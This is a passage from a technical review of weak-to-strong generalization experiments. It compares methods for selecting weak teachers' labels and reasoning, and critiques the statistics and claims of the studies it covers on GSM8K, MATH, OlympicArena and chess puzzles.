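| Weak floor | 4.40 | 11.60 | 13.60 |
| Full weak fine-tuning | 5.80 | 10.00 | 14.40 |
| In-context learning only | 11.40 | 12.60 | 11.80 |
| Hybrid model passed to Stage II | 14.00 | 14.20 | 14.80 |
| After Stage II with DPO | 12.00 | 11.60 | 13.40 |
| After Stage II with ORPO | 15.00 | 16.00 | 17.00 |
| Strong ceiling | 17.80 | 17.80 | 17.80 |

The test set has 500 questions, so one percentage point is five questions. With Gemma-2b as the teacher, the strong model answered only eight fewer questions correctly than its teacher after full weak fine-tuning. The hybrid models scored 1.6 to 3.0 points higher than in-context learning, a difference of at most about twice the standard error.

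It is not clear that adding disagreeing questions to the small agreed sets helped:

| Teacher | Training questions | Weak-solution model | Own-solution model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 448 agreed | 11.00 | 11.40 | 13.20 |
| Gemma-2b | 1,000, including disagreeing | 10.80 | 15.60 | 14.20 |
| Mistral-7b | 584 agreed | 12.40 | 15.60 | 14.20 |
| Mistral-7b | 2,000, including disagreeing | 14.80 | 13.60 | 14.80 |

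The additions improved the hybrid models by five questions and three questions. The own-solution model improved with Gemma-2b and got worse with Mistral-7b.

It is slightly uncertain which teacher used which of the larger sets. One appendix table attributes the scores for the 1,000-question set to Mistral-7b and those for the 2,000-question set to Gemma-2b. The main figure, the PGRs and the starting scores for Stage II agree with the version above, so the appendix table probably has two rows swapped. Some doubt remains because Mistral-7b's scores with agreed questions alone also include 15.60 and 14.20.

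On MATH, a small training set could outperform the full one if its answers were correct. Training on the 644 Gemma-2b solutions that an answer key marked correct gave 15.60% accuracy, compared with 11.00% for the 448 solutions chosen by agreement and 10.00% for all 6,000. With Mistral-7b, the 861 correct solutions gave 16.60%, while the 584 agreed ones gave 12.40%, less than the 14.40% from full weak fine-tuning. Filtering weak solutions by agreement therefore provided little or none of the benefit of an answer key on MATH, although it had provided most of that benefit on GSM8K.

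In Stage II, DPO lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points, and ORPO raised it by 1.0 to 2.2. Each of these changes could be due to chance. The evidence for a difference between the two methods is stronger, because ORPO scored 3.0 to 4.4 points higher than DPO with every teacher, or about two to three standard errors.

Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to DPO's loss, which has no term to keep the chosen response likely. Pang and colleagues found that chosen solutions became less likely during DPO training on GSM8K, even when the pairs were built from an answer key. Plain DPO brought the chat version of Llama2-70b to 61.8% accuracy, and adding a term that rewards the chosen solution's probability raised this to 73.1%. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) reports that plain DPO lowered one model's accuracy by 3.4 points on MATH and 7.0 on GSM8K, so DPO can do harm even without a weak teacher.

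But the loss is probably not the whole explanation, because DPO worked about as well as ORPO on GSM8K with Gemma-2b as the teacher. On MATH, the hybrid model's majority answers must also have been wrong more often, so more of the pairs favoured the wrong solution. ORPO used the same pairs, however, so its loss may have been less sensitive to the wrong ones.

### The claim to have passed the strong ceiling

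Yang and colleagues divided the MATH test by difficulty and found that the method worked best on easy problems. Llama2-7b solved only 3 of the 43 problems at level 1, yet the strong model trained from its answers solved more than 30% of them. At levels 4 and 5, the hardest, they report that the final model trained with ORPO did better than the strong ceiling. They see this as evidence that learning from incorrect solutions works.

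The evidence for this claim is a bar chart without exact values, based on small counts. Levels 4 and 5 contain 262 problems. If a model solves about 10% of them, the standard error of a difference is nearly five problems, so a convincing lead would need to be about ten problems. Over the whole test, the ceiling model solved 89 problems and the ORPO models solved 75, 80 and 85, so any lead they had on the hard problems came with a larger deficit on the 238 easier ones.

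Correct answers can also raise accuracy above the strong ceiling, which reflects only one way of using them, fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions. Pang and colleagues raised the chat version of Llama2-70b from 55.6% to 63.5% on GSM8K by such fine-tuning. They reached 81.6% with four rounds of preference training on the same problems, using the answer key to choose which of the model's own solutions to prefer. On MATH, preference training raised accuracy from 12.5% to 20.8%. A model given preference training can thus beat a fine-tuned one even if its labels are worse. Running both stages of the method with correct answers in place of the agreed and majority answers would give a fairer ceiling.

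### OlympicArena

In preliminary tests, Yang and colleagues found that Llama3-70b already did well on GSM8K and MATH with a few examples in its prompt, and that further training helped little or made it worse. *Full-Step-DPO* lists the instruction-tuned version of this model at 93.0% on GSM8K and 50.4% on MATH. The large improvements with Llama2-70b may therefore depend on how little of its ability that model showed before training.

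Yang and colleagues then used a harder dataset, released after Llama3-70b. *OlympicArena* (2024) describes it as 11,163 problems from 62 competitions, with 13 types of answer, including multiple choice. The experiment used only the English problems and left out programming tasks and a miscellaneous category, which left 6,020 training questions without answers and 313 test questions. Llama3-8b-instruct was the weak model and Llama3-70b the strong one. Because the answers took many forms, Yang and colleagues used the benchmark's own code to decide whether two answers matched.

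| Model | Correct answers out of 313 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct (weak floor) | 37 | 11.82% |
| Llama3-70b, in-context learning only | 27 | 8.63% |
| Llama3-70b, full weak fine-tuning | 39 | 12.46% |
| Llama3-70b, best Stage I model | 41 | 13.10% |
| Llama3-70b, hybrid model passed to Stage II | 37 | 11.82% |
| Llama3-70b after Stage II | 49 | 15.65% |

When given only four examples, the larger model did worse than its teacher, whereas on GSM8K it had done better. The filter kept 746 questions in the first round, about 12% of the total. Stage I improved little or not at all on full weak fine-tuning, and the hybrid model only matched the teacher. Nearly all of the final advantage came from Stage II.

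That advantage is ten questions, or 3.19 points, over full weak fine-tuning. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for the uncertainty of such a comparison. If the two scores are treated as independent, the calculation is:

Standard error after Stage II: √(0.1565 × 0.8435 / 313) ≈ 2.05 points

Standard error after full weak fine-tuning: √(0.1246 × 0.8754 / 313) ≈ 1.87 points

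Standard error of the difference: √(2.05² + 1.87²) ≈ 2.78 points

95% confidence interval: 3.19 ± 1.96 × 2.78, or about −2.2 to +8.6 points

Both models answered the same questions, so a paired comparison would be more precise. That comparison requires knowing which questions each model got right, but Wang's rule suggests a standard error of about 2.05 points and an interval from −0.8 to +7.2. With either comparison, the result is compatible with no improvement. At the same accuracies, a test would need about 500 questions for the paired interval to exclude zero.

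Yang and colleagues present this experiment as closer to future conditions, since nobody supplied answers to the training questions and the teacher had no preparation on the task. Without those answers, the experiment has no strong ceiling, and nobody measured how many of the 746 agreed answers were correct. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that a 70-billion-parameter model is only a stand-in for a system beyond human ability, which might respond differently.

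## Experiments on choosing which weak answers to keep

Agreement filtering drops every question that the weak model gets right and the strong model gets wrong. Other selection rules use other criteria and can keep some of those questions. They also differ in how many correct answers someone has to supply.

| Rule | How it selects training answers | Correct answers needed for selection |
|---|---|---|
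| Agreement filtering | Compares the weak and strong models' final answers | None |
| Repeated sampling | Checks how often the weak model gives the same answer | None, except to choose a threshold |
| Reward model | Trains a classifier on agreed answers and the student's disagreeing answers | None |
| Predicted knowledge | Predicts whether the strong model can answer the question itself | A labelled dataset of related questions |
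| Trust function | Reads the weak model's internal state after it answers | A labelled dataset in the same format |

### Keeping the answers that the weak model repeats

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, by Shi, Cheng and colleagues, tests a filter that needs only the weak model. The weak model solves each question ten times, and its majority answer becomes the weak label. The question stays in the training data if a large enough share of the ten solutions end in that answer. This share is the same measure of confidence that Yang and colleagues apply to the strong model in Stage II.

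The experiments used Yang and colleagues' questions and two pairs of models. Llama 3 8B Instruct taught Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B Chat taught DeepSeek 67B. These are some of the test accuracies, in percent, at different thresholds:

| Samples that must agree | Llama 3, GSM8K | DeepSeek, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter (full weak fine-tuning) | 75.20 | 62.39 | 27.2 | 16.8 |
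| 30% | 79.37 | 68.68 | 27.2 | 21.2 |
| 50% | 78.99 | 69.74 | 30.0 | 17.6 |
| 70% | 80.28 | 71.11 | 34.4 | 16.4 |
| 90% | 80.13 | 68.38 | 32.6 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 78.16 | 67.55 | 22.6 | not listed |
| Weak floor | 74.80 | 48.36 | 23.8 | 11.4 |
| Strong ceiling | 80.36 | 75.66 | 33.2 | 19.6 |

On GSM8K, every threshold beat full weak fine-tuning. On MATH, the best threshold was 70% for Llama 3 and 30% for DeepSeek, and the DeepSeek student did worse with any threshold of 60% or more than with no filter. With the strictest filter, the Llama 3 student scored below its own teacher.

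Stricter thresholds consistently raised the share of correct labels, so wrong labels can't explain the decline. Shi and colleagues attribute it to the problems the filter removes. A weak model gives consistent answers mainly to easy problems. On MATH, stricter filtering lowered the average difficulty level of the training problems from 3.48 to 2.66 and the share of counting and probability problems from 10.79% to 4.31%. However, a stricter filter also leaves fewer problems, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a smaller training set from that of an easier one.

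The second stage aims to recover the discarded questions. The student trained on the filtered data answers them, and its confident answers are added to the training set. The original strong model then trains on the combined data with ordinary fine-tuning, without the preference pairs that Yang and colleagues use.

The student's answers also need a filter. With Llama 3 on GSM8K, adding all of them left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 1.23 points, while adding only the confident ones raised it by 0.68 to 1.90 points. These gains were small, but all 16 combinations of thresholds beat the first-stage model. On MATH, only 4 of 15 combinations did, so the second stage helps Llama 3 there only with the right thresholds, although Shi and colleagues describe it as a consistent improvement. They leave automatic threshold selection to future work.

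### PGR above 100%

With Llama 3 on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 75.20% with full weak fine-tuning to 80.28% after the first stage and 81.50% after the second. The corresponding PGRs are 7.19%, 98.56% and 120.50%. These figures look dramatic because the weak floor and the strong ceiling are only 5.56 points apart:

(81.50 − 74.80) / (80.36 − 74.80) = 6.70 / 5.56 ≈ 120.5%

A one-point change in accuracy therefore changes PGR by 18 points. The final model beat the ceiling by 1.14 points, or 15 questions out of 1,319, and the standard error of such a difference is about 1.1 points by Wang's rule. The 81.50% is also the best test score among the 16 combinations, and selecting the best score favours lucky results. The first stage's gain of 5.08 points over full weak fine-tuning is much too large to be due to chance.

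The ceiling was also low compared with the 93.0% that *Full-Step-DPO* lists for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, so a student can exceed it while much of its ability remains unused.

One of the published MATH results contains an error. The text gives an increase from 18.2% to 35.2% in accuracy and from 36.17% to 121.28% in PGR. With a floor of 23.8% and a ceiling of 33.2%, the first accuracy does not match its PGR:

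(18.2 − 23.8) / (33.2 − 23.8) ≈ −60%

(27.2 − 23.8) / (33.2 − 23.8) ≈ 36.17%

The full table of results lists 27.2%, so the method improved accuracy by 8.0 points on MATH, not 17.0.

The best DeepSeek student's lead over the ceiling also shrank on a larger test set. It scored 21.8% on the usual 500 MATH problems, 2.2 points above the ceiling, for a PGR of 126.83%. On about 5,000 problems, it scored 20.9%, 0.8 points above the ceiling, for a PGR of 107.24%.

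### Training on the strong model's own answers

The second stage of this method assumes that a student can learn from its own answers. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, tested this without selecting which answers to keep. They trained Qwen1.5 models on eight datasets at once, covering mathematics, science, planning, logic and other skills. Each student learned from a smaller model's labels and then relabelled the same questions. The student's labels were more accurate than the smaller model's.

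Even so, a new copy of the strong model trained on the student's labels did worse than the first student. Combining the two sets of labels helped, but was still no better than training on the weak labels alone. A label's usefulness therefore depends on more than its accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence and a lack of diversity. They argue that training a model on its own output strengthens its existing beliefs, including false ones, while a weak model's answers add something different. Their evidence for overconfidence is indirect, since they infer it from questions that the student got wrong despite having trained on a correct weak label. The result doesn't contradict that of Shi and colleagues, who used the student's answers only where the student was confident, and only on questions whose weak labels they had discarded.

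As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues train a reward model to select among the weak answers. This model starts as a copy of the strong model and learns to separate two kinds of answer:

- The positive examples are answers on which the weak model and the trained student agree.
- The negative examples are the student's answers to questions on which the two disagree.

The reward model then classifies all the weak model's answers, including those that differ from the student's, and keeps the positive ones. Agreement is used only to produce the reward model's training data. On questions where the two models disagreed, the reward model kept a higher proportion of the correct weak answers, which agreement filtering would have discarded.

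Many of the negative examples are correct, because the student is right more often than the weak model when they disagree. Zhou and colleagues accept this because they want data that differs from what the student already produces. The reward model also scores only weak answers, so it is never used to choose between the student's answer and the weak model's.

The strong model trains first on all the weak labels and then on the selected ones. Skipping the first step lowered accuracy, so even the unfiltered labels helped somewhat as preparation. With the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, the method raised PGR from about 30% to about 50%. The method brought little improvement for a seven-billion-parameter student, which already scored highly and had mostly correct labels to learn from. In a later test with students of up to 72 billion parameters, PGR stayed above 30%.

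### Predicting what the strong model knows

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead use the strong model's own answers only where they are likely to be right. (This is not the Lang who developed the theory of pseudolabel correction.) They train the strong model to estimate P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that it knows the answer to a question. The model first answers questions from ARC, a labelled set of science questions. They label each question "know" if the model's answer was correct and "don't know" if it wasn't, then train the model to predict that label from the question.

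The strong model then trains on the target questions as follows:

- If P(IK) is above 0.8, the training label is the strong model's own answer.
- Otherwise, the training label is the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

The adjustment relies on the idea that similar questions tend to have similar labels. It compares each question with the others in the same training batch, using the strong model's internal representations, and gives closer questions more weight:

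smoothed label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of the batch's labels

Suppose the weak model gives "correct" a probability of 0.3 and the weighted average is 0.9. The smoothed label is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. Smoothing moves a label by at most 0.1, so it rarely changes which answer is more probable.

Lang, Huang and Li tested the method on yes-or-no versions of three datasets, with Qwen-14B as the strong model. The fifth column gives the best result from five alternative loss functions, including Burns and colleagues' confidence loss.

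| Weak model | Dataset | Weak floor | Full weak fine-tuning | Best alternative loss | Selective method | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.70 | 77.90 | 82.20 | 83.30 | 93.40 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.91 | 65.89 | 66.29 | 68.64 | 89.91 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.17 | 71.99 | 74.10 | 75.11 | 89.72 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.80 | 88.10 | 89.60 | 90.60 | 93.40 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.92 | 80.85 | 83.33 | 83.39 | 89.91 |
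| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.13 | 81.37 | 82.95 | 83.85 | 89.72 |

The selective method scored highest every time, but it usually beat the best alternative by about one point. With GPT-2 as the teacher, most of the gap on BoolQ and CosmosQA remained.

Part of the improvement came from the extra labelled data rather than selection. In one comparison, the strong model learned to predict P(IK) from the ARC questions but still trained on every weak label. With Qwen-1.8B as the teacher, this training alone produced about a third to three quarters of the method's gain over full weak fine-tuning. Removing the P(IK) predictions from the full method lowered the score by 0.7 to 2.5 points, and removing the smoothing lowered it by 0.3 to 0.7.

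The classifier's predictions of which questions the strong model can answer don't transfer to every subject. Its AUC is the probability that it gives a question the model can answer a higher score than one it can't, so guessing gives 50%. When trained on labelled science questions from ARC, the classifier reached 89% on SciQ and about 79% on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but only 48% on the mathematical reasoning questions in GSM8K, no better than guessing. Training it on GSM8K itself raised this to 69%.

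### Reading the weak model's internal state

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, look inside the weak model for signs that an answer is wrong. A trust function is any rule that scores a weak answer between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct. Theirs is a small neural network that takes as input the numbers the weak model's last layer computes at the answer's final word or word fragment.

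The weak model first answers questions from a labelled source dataset, and a program marks each answer right or wrong. The network learns to predict these marks. It then scores the weak model's answers to the target questions, and the student trains on the highest-scoring ones. Scoring takes little extra computation because the weak model already computes the required numbers when it answers.

On chess puzzles, the AUC was 96% when the state was read at the end of the answer, but only 74% when it was read at the end of the question. The AUC also rose with the amount of labelled data, from 76% with 100 labelled puzzles to 84% with 1,000 and 96% with 50,000.

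#### Comparison with agreement between two weak teachers

The main comparison used five multiple-choice datasets. The trust function was trained on labelled questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and then selected answers to the training questions of the other datasets. Competing rules, including one that kept the answers on which two weak teachers agreed, selected the same number of answers. The table below shows the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter student, OLMo2-13B, whose teacher averaged 43.1%. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

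| Training answers for OLMo2-13B | Average, five datasets | OpenBookQA | Average, other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 73.8 | 65.4 | 75.9 |
| Unfiltered weak labels | 74.7 | 54.2 | 79.8 |
| Weak teacher's most confident answers | 75.1 | 55.4 | 80.0 |
| Agreement between two weak teachers | 76.7 | 61.8 | 80.4 |
| Best public reward model | 78.4 | 70.6 | 80.4 |
| Trust function | 80.9 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
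| Correct labels | 81.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure progress from the untrained student's score, rather than from the teacher's as PGR does. By this measure, selecting answers by agreement recovered 39% of the benefit of training on correct labels, and selecting them with the trust function recovered 96%. PGR would be misleading here because the student was already much better than its teacher and would have had a PGR of about 81% without any training.

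Most of the trust function's lead over agreement comes from OpenBookQA, where it was ahead by 17 points. On the other four datasets, it was ahead by one point on average. On OpenBookQA, the student did worse after training on answers that the two teachers agreed on than it did with no training.

The purity formula may explain why agreement did so badly there. The OLMo2 teacher answered 33.4% of the OpenBookQA test questions correctly, and each question has four options. If two teachers are each right 35% of the time and their errors are independent, only about 47% of their agreed answers are correct. Agreement with a strong model would give a higher share of correct answers, so this experiment is weak evidence about the filter that Yang and colleagues use.

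The trust function's AUC was 100% on OpenBookQA and above 99% on the two ARC datasets, but only 78% on SciQ and 69% on SocialIQA. Overlap between the datasets is a likely reason for the high scores. The labelled MMLU data contained about 100,000 questions, far more than the MMLU test, so it probably included the auxiliary training questions distributed with MMLU, which come from older datasets including ARC and OpenBookQA. If so, the trust function had already been trained on the correct answers to many of the target questions.

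Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that trust functions trained on MMLU did better on the five datasets than trust functions trained on those datasets themselves, which they attribute instead to MMLU's larger size. More data does help, but it doesn't explain why the results on SciQ and SocialIQA are so much lower. Those two datasets are probably the fairer test. With OLMo2-13B, the trust function beat agreement by 1.9 points on SciQ and 0.5 points on SocialIQA.

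Keeping only the labels on which teachers agreed also did poorly with larger Qwen3 students. For students of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, it lowered average accuracy by about one point compared with unfiltered labels, while the trust function raised it by about one point.

#### Mathematics

The mathematics experiments used reinforcement learning with rewards based on the selected weak answers instead of correct ones. For the Qwen3 models, the trust function was trained on MATH and selected answers to problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. These models were tested on AIME competition problems. For the Llama student, the trust function was trained on GSM8K and selected 500 answers to MATH problems, and the student was tested on MATH-500.

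| Teacher and student | Untrained | Unfiltered weak labels | Trust function | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 27.2 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemma3-1B and Llama3.1-8B | 45.76 | 42.96 | 51.08 | 51.72 |

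With Qwen3 students, unfiltered labels recovered 72% to 85% of the benefit of correct labels, and the trust function raised this to between 89% and 93%. In three of the four pairings, the trust function added less than one percentage point of accuracy. The researchers used the teacher's measured accuracy at each difficulty level to decide how many problems to draw from that level for the unfiltered baseline, so the baseline was not entirely random.

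Earlier research had found that Qwen models can improve in reinforcement learning even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore added the Llama student, which belongs to a family less prone to this. Training on unfiltered labels lowered its accuracy, as did both rules based on the teacher's confidence, while the trust function raised it by 5.3 points. The filter evidently matters much more when a student's improvement depends on the labels. However, this result comes from only one teacher-student pairing, tested on 500 problems.

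The trust function also favours easy questions. With Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher, 57% of the problems selected from Omni-MATH came from the easiest of five difficulty bands, which made up only 12% of the pool. Shi and colleagues blame the same shift for the failure of strict filtering, but here the students still improved.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty more directly in chess by drawing random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty as the trust function's selection but without its cleaner labels. Compared with ordinary random selection, the easier mix helped students of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and slightly hurt those of 8 and 14 billion. Losing hard questions may therefore harm some students but not others. Selection can also use criteria other than correctness and difficulty. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects weak labels for training a model to score steps of biological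 reasoning, partly by where each example lies relative to the model's decision boundary.

#### A chain of teachers

A student that becomes better than its teacher can teach a larger student. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried this on chess puzzles, starting with Qwen3-0.6B and ending with Qwen3-14B. At each step, the latest student labelled new puzzles, and a trust function selected which of its answers to use for training the next student.

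| How Qwen3-14B learned chess | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Chain of teachers, unfiltered labels | 39.1 |
| Correct labels | 40.0 |
| Directly from Qwen3-0.6B, trust function | 44.1 |
| Directly from Qwen3-8B, trust function | 46.1 |
| Chain of teachers, trust function | 48.2 |

The filtered chain beat training on correct labels by 8.2 points, mainly because of which puzzles it used. The model trained on correct labels saw a random sample of puzzles. In the direct transfer from Qwen3-0.6B, replacing the weak labels on the selected puzzles with correct ones gave 43.6%, almost the same as the 44.1% with weak labels.

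The result did not extend to the OLMo2 models. OLMo2-13B solved 41.5% of the puzzles after trust filtering and 54.5% after training on correct labels. The chain also depends on having many solved puzzles to train the trust functions. In the tests on data size, the strongest trust function used 50,000 solved puzzles, as many as the student trained on, so anyone with that many could train the student directly on correct answers.

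#### The need for labelled data

A trust function has to learn from questions in the same format as the target questions. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained one on chess and applied it to multiple-choice questions, its AUC was 56%, barely better than guessing. Transfer from MATH to the harder Omni-MATH worked better, with an AUC of 81% to 83% for the Qwen3 teachers, but 27% to 32% of the selected answers were still wrong.

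The experiments also used the correct answers to the target questions. In the multiple-choice tests, the number of training examples equalled the number of questions the teacher had answered correctly, up to 2,000. Someone without the correct answers would have to choose this number another way.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose checking a small labelled sample of the target questions. Suppose n answers in the sample score above some threshold and a share r̂ of them are wrong. For a threshold fixed in advance, the true error rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than:

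r̂ + √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

On chess, they labelled 3,000 puzzles, set δ to 0.1 and looked for the lowest threshold that kept this bound under 10%. About 474 answers passed. The square-root term is then about 4.9 percentage points, so at most about 5% of those answers could be wrong if the bound was to stay under 10%. On new puzzles, fewer than 10% of the answers that passed were wrong, but only 16% passed.

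The guarantee does not strictly hold here, because they chose the threshold after looking at the sample. Correcting for the 3,000 possible thresholds raises the square-root term to about 10.4 points, which exceeds the limit even if every answer in the sample is correct. A valid guarantee would require fewer candidate thresholds or a second labelled sample.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) concludes that choosing the weak teacher that will help a particular student most requires some correct labels, because unlabelled data alone does not determine which teacher that is. The number of labels needed to choose among m teachers depends on a quantity no larger than m − 1, and not on the size of the student's internal representation.

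## Experiments on training with a weak model's written reasoning

The selection rules described so far try to keep solutions with correct final answers. But a weak model can choose the right method and still get a wrong answer because of one arithmetic slip. Dropping that solution is wasteful if the strong model could have learned from its steps. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether strong models can learn from such solutions. They trained strong models on weak models' solutions with correct answers, on those with wrong answers, and on both kinds together.

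The students were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The main teachers were smaller Qwen2.5 models. They were often wrong, but they had already learned to reason through reinforcement learning on MATH, with rewards for matching the known correct answers.

The training problems came from the harder levels of MATH. Each teacher wrote one step-by-step solution to every problem, and the student learned to reproduce these solutions by ordinary fine-tuning. The tests were MATH-500, OlympiadBench, Minerva (undergraduate science and mathematics), AMC 2023 (40 competition problems) and GPQA. The baselines were the same students after reinforcement learning on correct answers and after fine-tuning on LIMO, a set of high-quality written solutions.

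### The claim of recovering 94% of the gains

These are the MATH-500 results for the smallest student, in percent:

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.5B teacher | 1.5B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own accuracy | 32.2 | 59.0 |
| Student before training | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Student trained on all solutions | 52.0 | 71.2 |
| Student trained on solutions with correct answers | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| Student after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 80.2 |

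Yuan and colleagues use a version of PGR in which the ceiling is the student's score after reinforcement learning. With the 1.5B teacher, it gives:

Correct answers only: (79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0) ≈ 94.3%

All solutions: (71.2 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0) ≈ 57.5%

Yuan and colleagues published a version of their paper in 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They state in its abstract that weak supervision recovers close to 94% of the gains of reinforcement learning. That figure comes from one teacher, one student and one test, and selecting the solutions required an answer key. Without the key, weak supervision recovers about 58% of the gains.

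The measure can also be positive when training makes the student worse. Training on all of the 0.5B teacher's solutions lowered the student's accuracy by 8.2 points, but the formula still gives a recovery of 41% because its baseline is the teacher's accuracy, not the student's accuracy before training.

The 1.5B teacher's correct solutions worked better than LIMO's solutions, which brought the student to 70.4%. Training on the teacher's correct solutions also took about 1/25 as long as reinforcement learning, but this saving depends on having a teacher that has already gone through reinforcement learning.

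### Teacher size and reasoning ability

Yuan and colleagues also compared these teachers with Qwen2.5 models that had not gone through reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 71.2% on MATH-500 with the 1.5B reasoning teacher and 67.2% with a 32B teacher that lacked this training. On AMC, the 32B teacher was more accurate than the 1.5B one (42.5% against 27.5%), but its student scored 40.0%, no better than before training, while the 1.5B teacher's student scored 52.5%.

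Among teachers trained without reinforcement learning, increasing the size from 1.5B to 32B brought no meaningful improvement. Larger reasoning teachers did help at first. For the 32B student on MATH-500, moving from a 1.5B to a 7B teacher raised performance by 11.4%, but moving from 7B to 32B added only 0.4%.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that a teacher's reasoning ability matters more than its size or accuracy. Their evidence on size is good, but their evidence on accuracy is weaker because the two teachers had similar accuracy on MATH-500 (59.0% and 60.4%) and the students' lead on AMC amounts to five questions. Reinforcement learning also changes several things, including the length and layout of solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the reasoning.

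### Solutions with wrong answers

To find out whether correct answers are necessary, Yuan and colleagues trained students on only the solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The table gives average accuracy over the five tests, in percent:

| Student and teacher | Before training | Wrong answers only | All solutions | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student, 1.5B teacher | 30.71 | 43.77 | 45.57 | 50.76 |
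| 14B student, 7B teacher | 35.91 | 50.28 | 50.02 | 53.18 |
| 32B student, 14B teacher | 38.92 | 55.94 | 58.73 | 59.83 |

Training on solutions with wrong answers produced 65% to 83% of the improvement that training on correct ones did, so a model can learn from them. But training on only the correct solutions always worked better than training on the full set, which includes all of them. Adding the wrong solutions lowered performance by 5.2 points with the weakest teacher and 1.1 points with the strongest.

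A solution with a wrong answer can still contain sound reasoning. One of Yuan and colleagues' examples asks for the last digit of a count of nested sets. The correct method gives the sum 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰, which ends in 5. The weak teacher reached this sum but took 5¹⁰ to end in 0, so it answered 0. Before training on the teacher's solutions, the student used a wrong formula, 3¹⁰. After training, it found the right sum and answer. A filter based on final answers would drop a solution like the teacher's.

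### What the student may be learning

The student may be learning the form of extended reasoning, such as planning a solution, splitting it into steps and checking them, rather than new mathematical facts. This would explain why wrong solutions help, and it fits Burns and colleagues' view that weak labels bring out knowledge the strong model already has.

The length of the answers is consistent with this, though longer answers could accompany either kind of learning. On AMC, the 7B student's average answer grew from 883 to 1,546 tokens after training on the 1.5B teacher's solutions, and the 32B student's grew from 600 to 1,374. Both wrote longer answers than the same models did after reinforcement learning.

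A more direct test would train students on altered versions of the same solutions, keeping the problems and the number of solutions fixed. One version would keep the structure of each solution but replace its numbers and intermediate results with wrong ones. Another would keep the correct steps but shuffle their order. If students mainly learn form, wrong numbers should hurt their performance only a little, while shuffling should hurt it a lot. Yuan and colleagues' comparison is only a rough substitute for this test, because their wrong solutions contain many correct steps and probably come from harder problems.

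### Transferring what reinforcement learning changed

Fine-tuning on a weak model's solutions teaches the student the weak model's habits, good and bad. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, try to transfer only what the weak model gained from reinforcement learning. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solution, and training moves its probability for each next token towards the teacher's. Feng and colleagues instead compare two copies of the weak model, one from before reinforcement learning (π_ref) and one from after it (π_T). The reward for token v, after the text s that the student has written so far, is:

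r(v) = log π_T(v|s) − log π_ref(v|s)

A token's reward is log 2 ≈ 0.69 if reinforcement learning doubled the weak model's probability for it, and −0.69 if reinforcement learning halved that probability. A token whose probability did not change gets no reward, so the reward excludes preferences the weak model had before reinforcement learning. The formula for the reward in the derivation of DPO justifies this choice. A penalty keeps the student close to its starting point.

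The weak model in the main experiment had 1.5 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning had raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 28.5% to 51.3%.

| Student | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B improved even though they were already better than the weak model. Ordinary distillation from the same teacher lowered R1-Distill-7B's score from 56.7% to about 50%.

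The transfer to Qwen3-1.7B took about 4 hours on 8 GPUs. Feng and colleagues compare this with an earlier project that needed at least a week on 32 GPUs to reach a similar score by direct reinforcement learning. The 4 hours exclude the weak model's training. In a comparison that includes it, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs for a 1.5B model and about 320 hours for the 7B model. Training the small model and transferring the change therefore took about half as long as training the 7B model directly for the same number of steps, and gave the 7B model higher accuracy.

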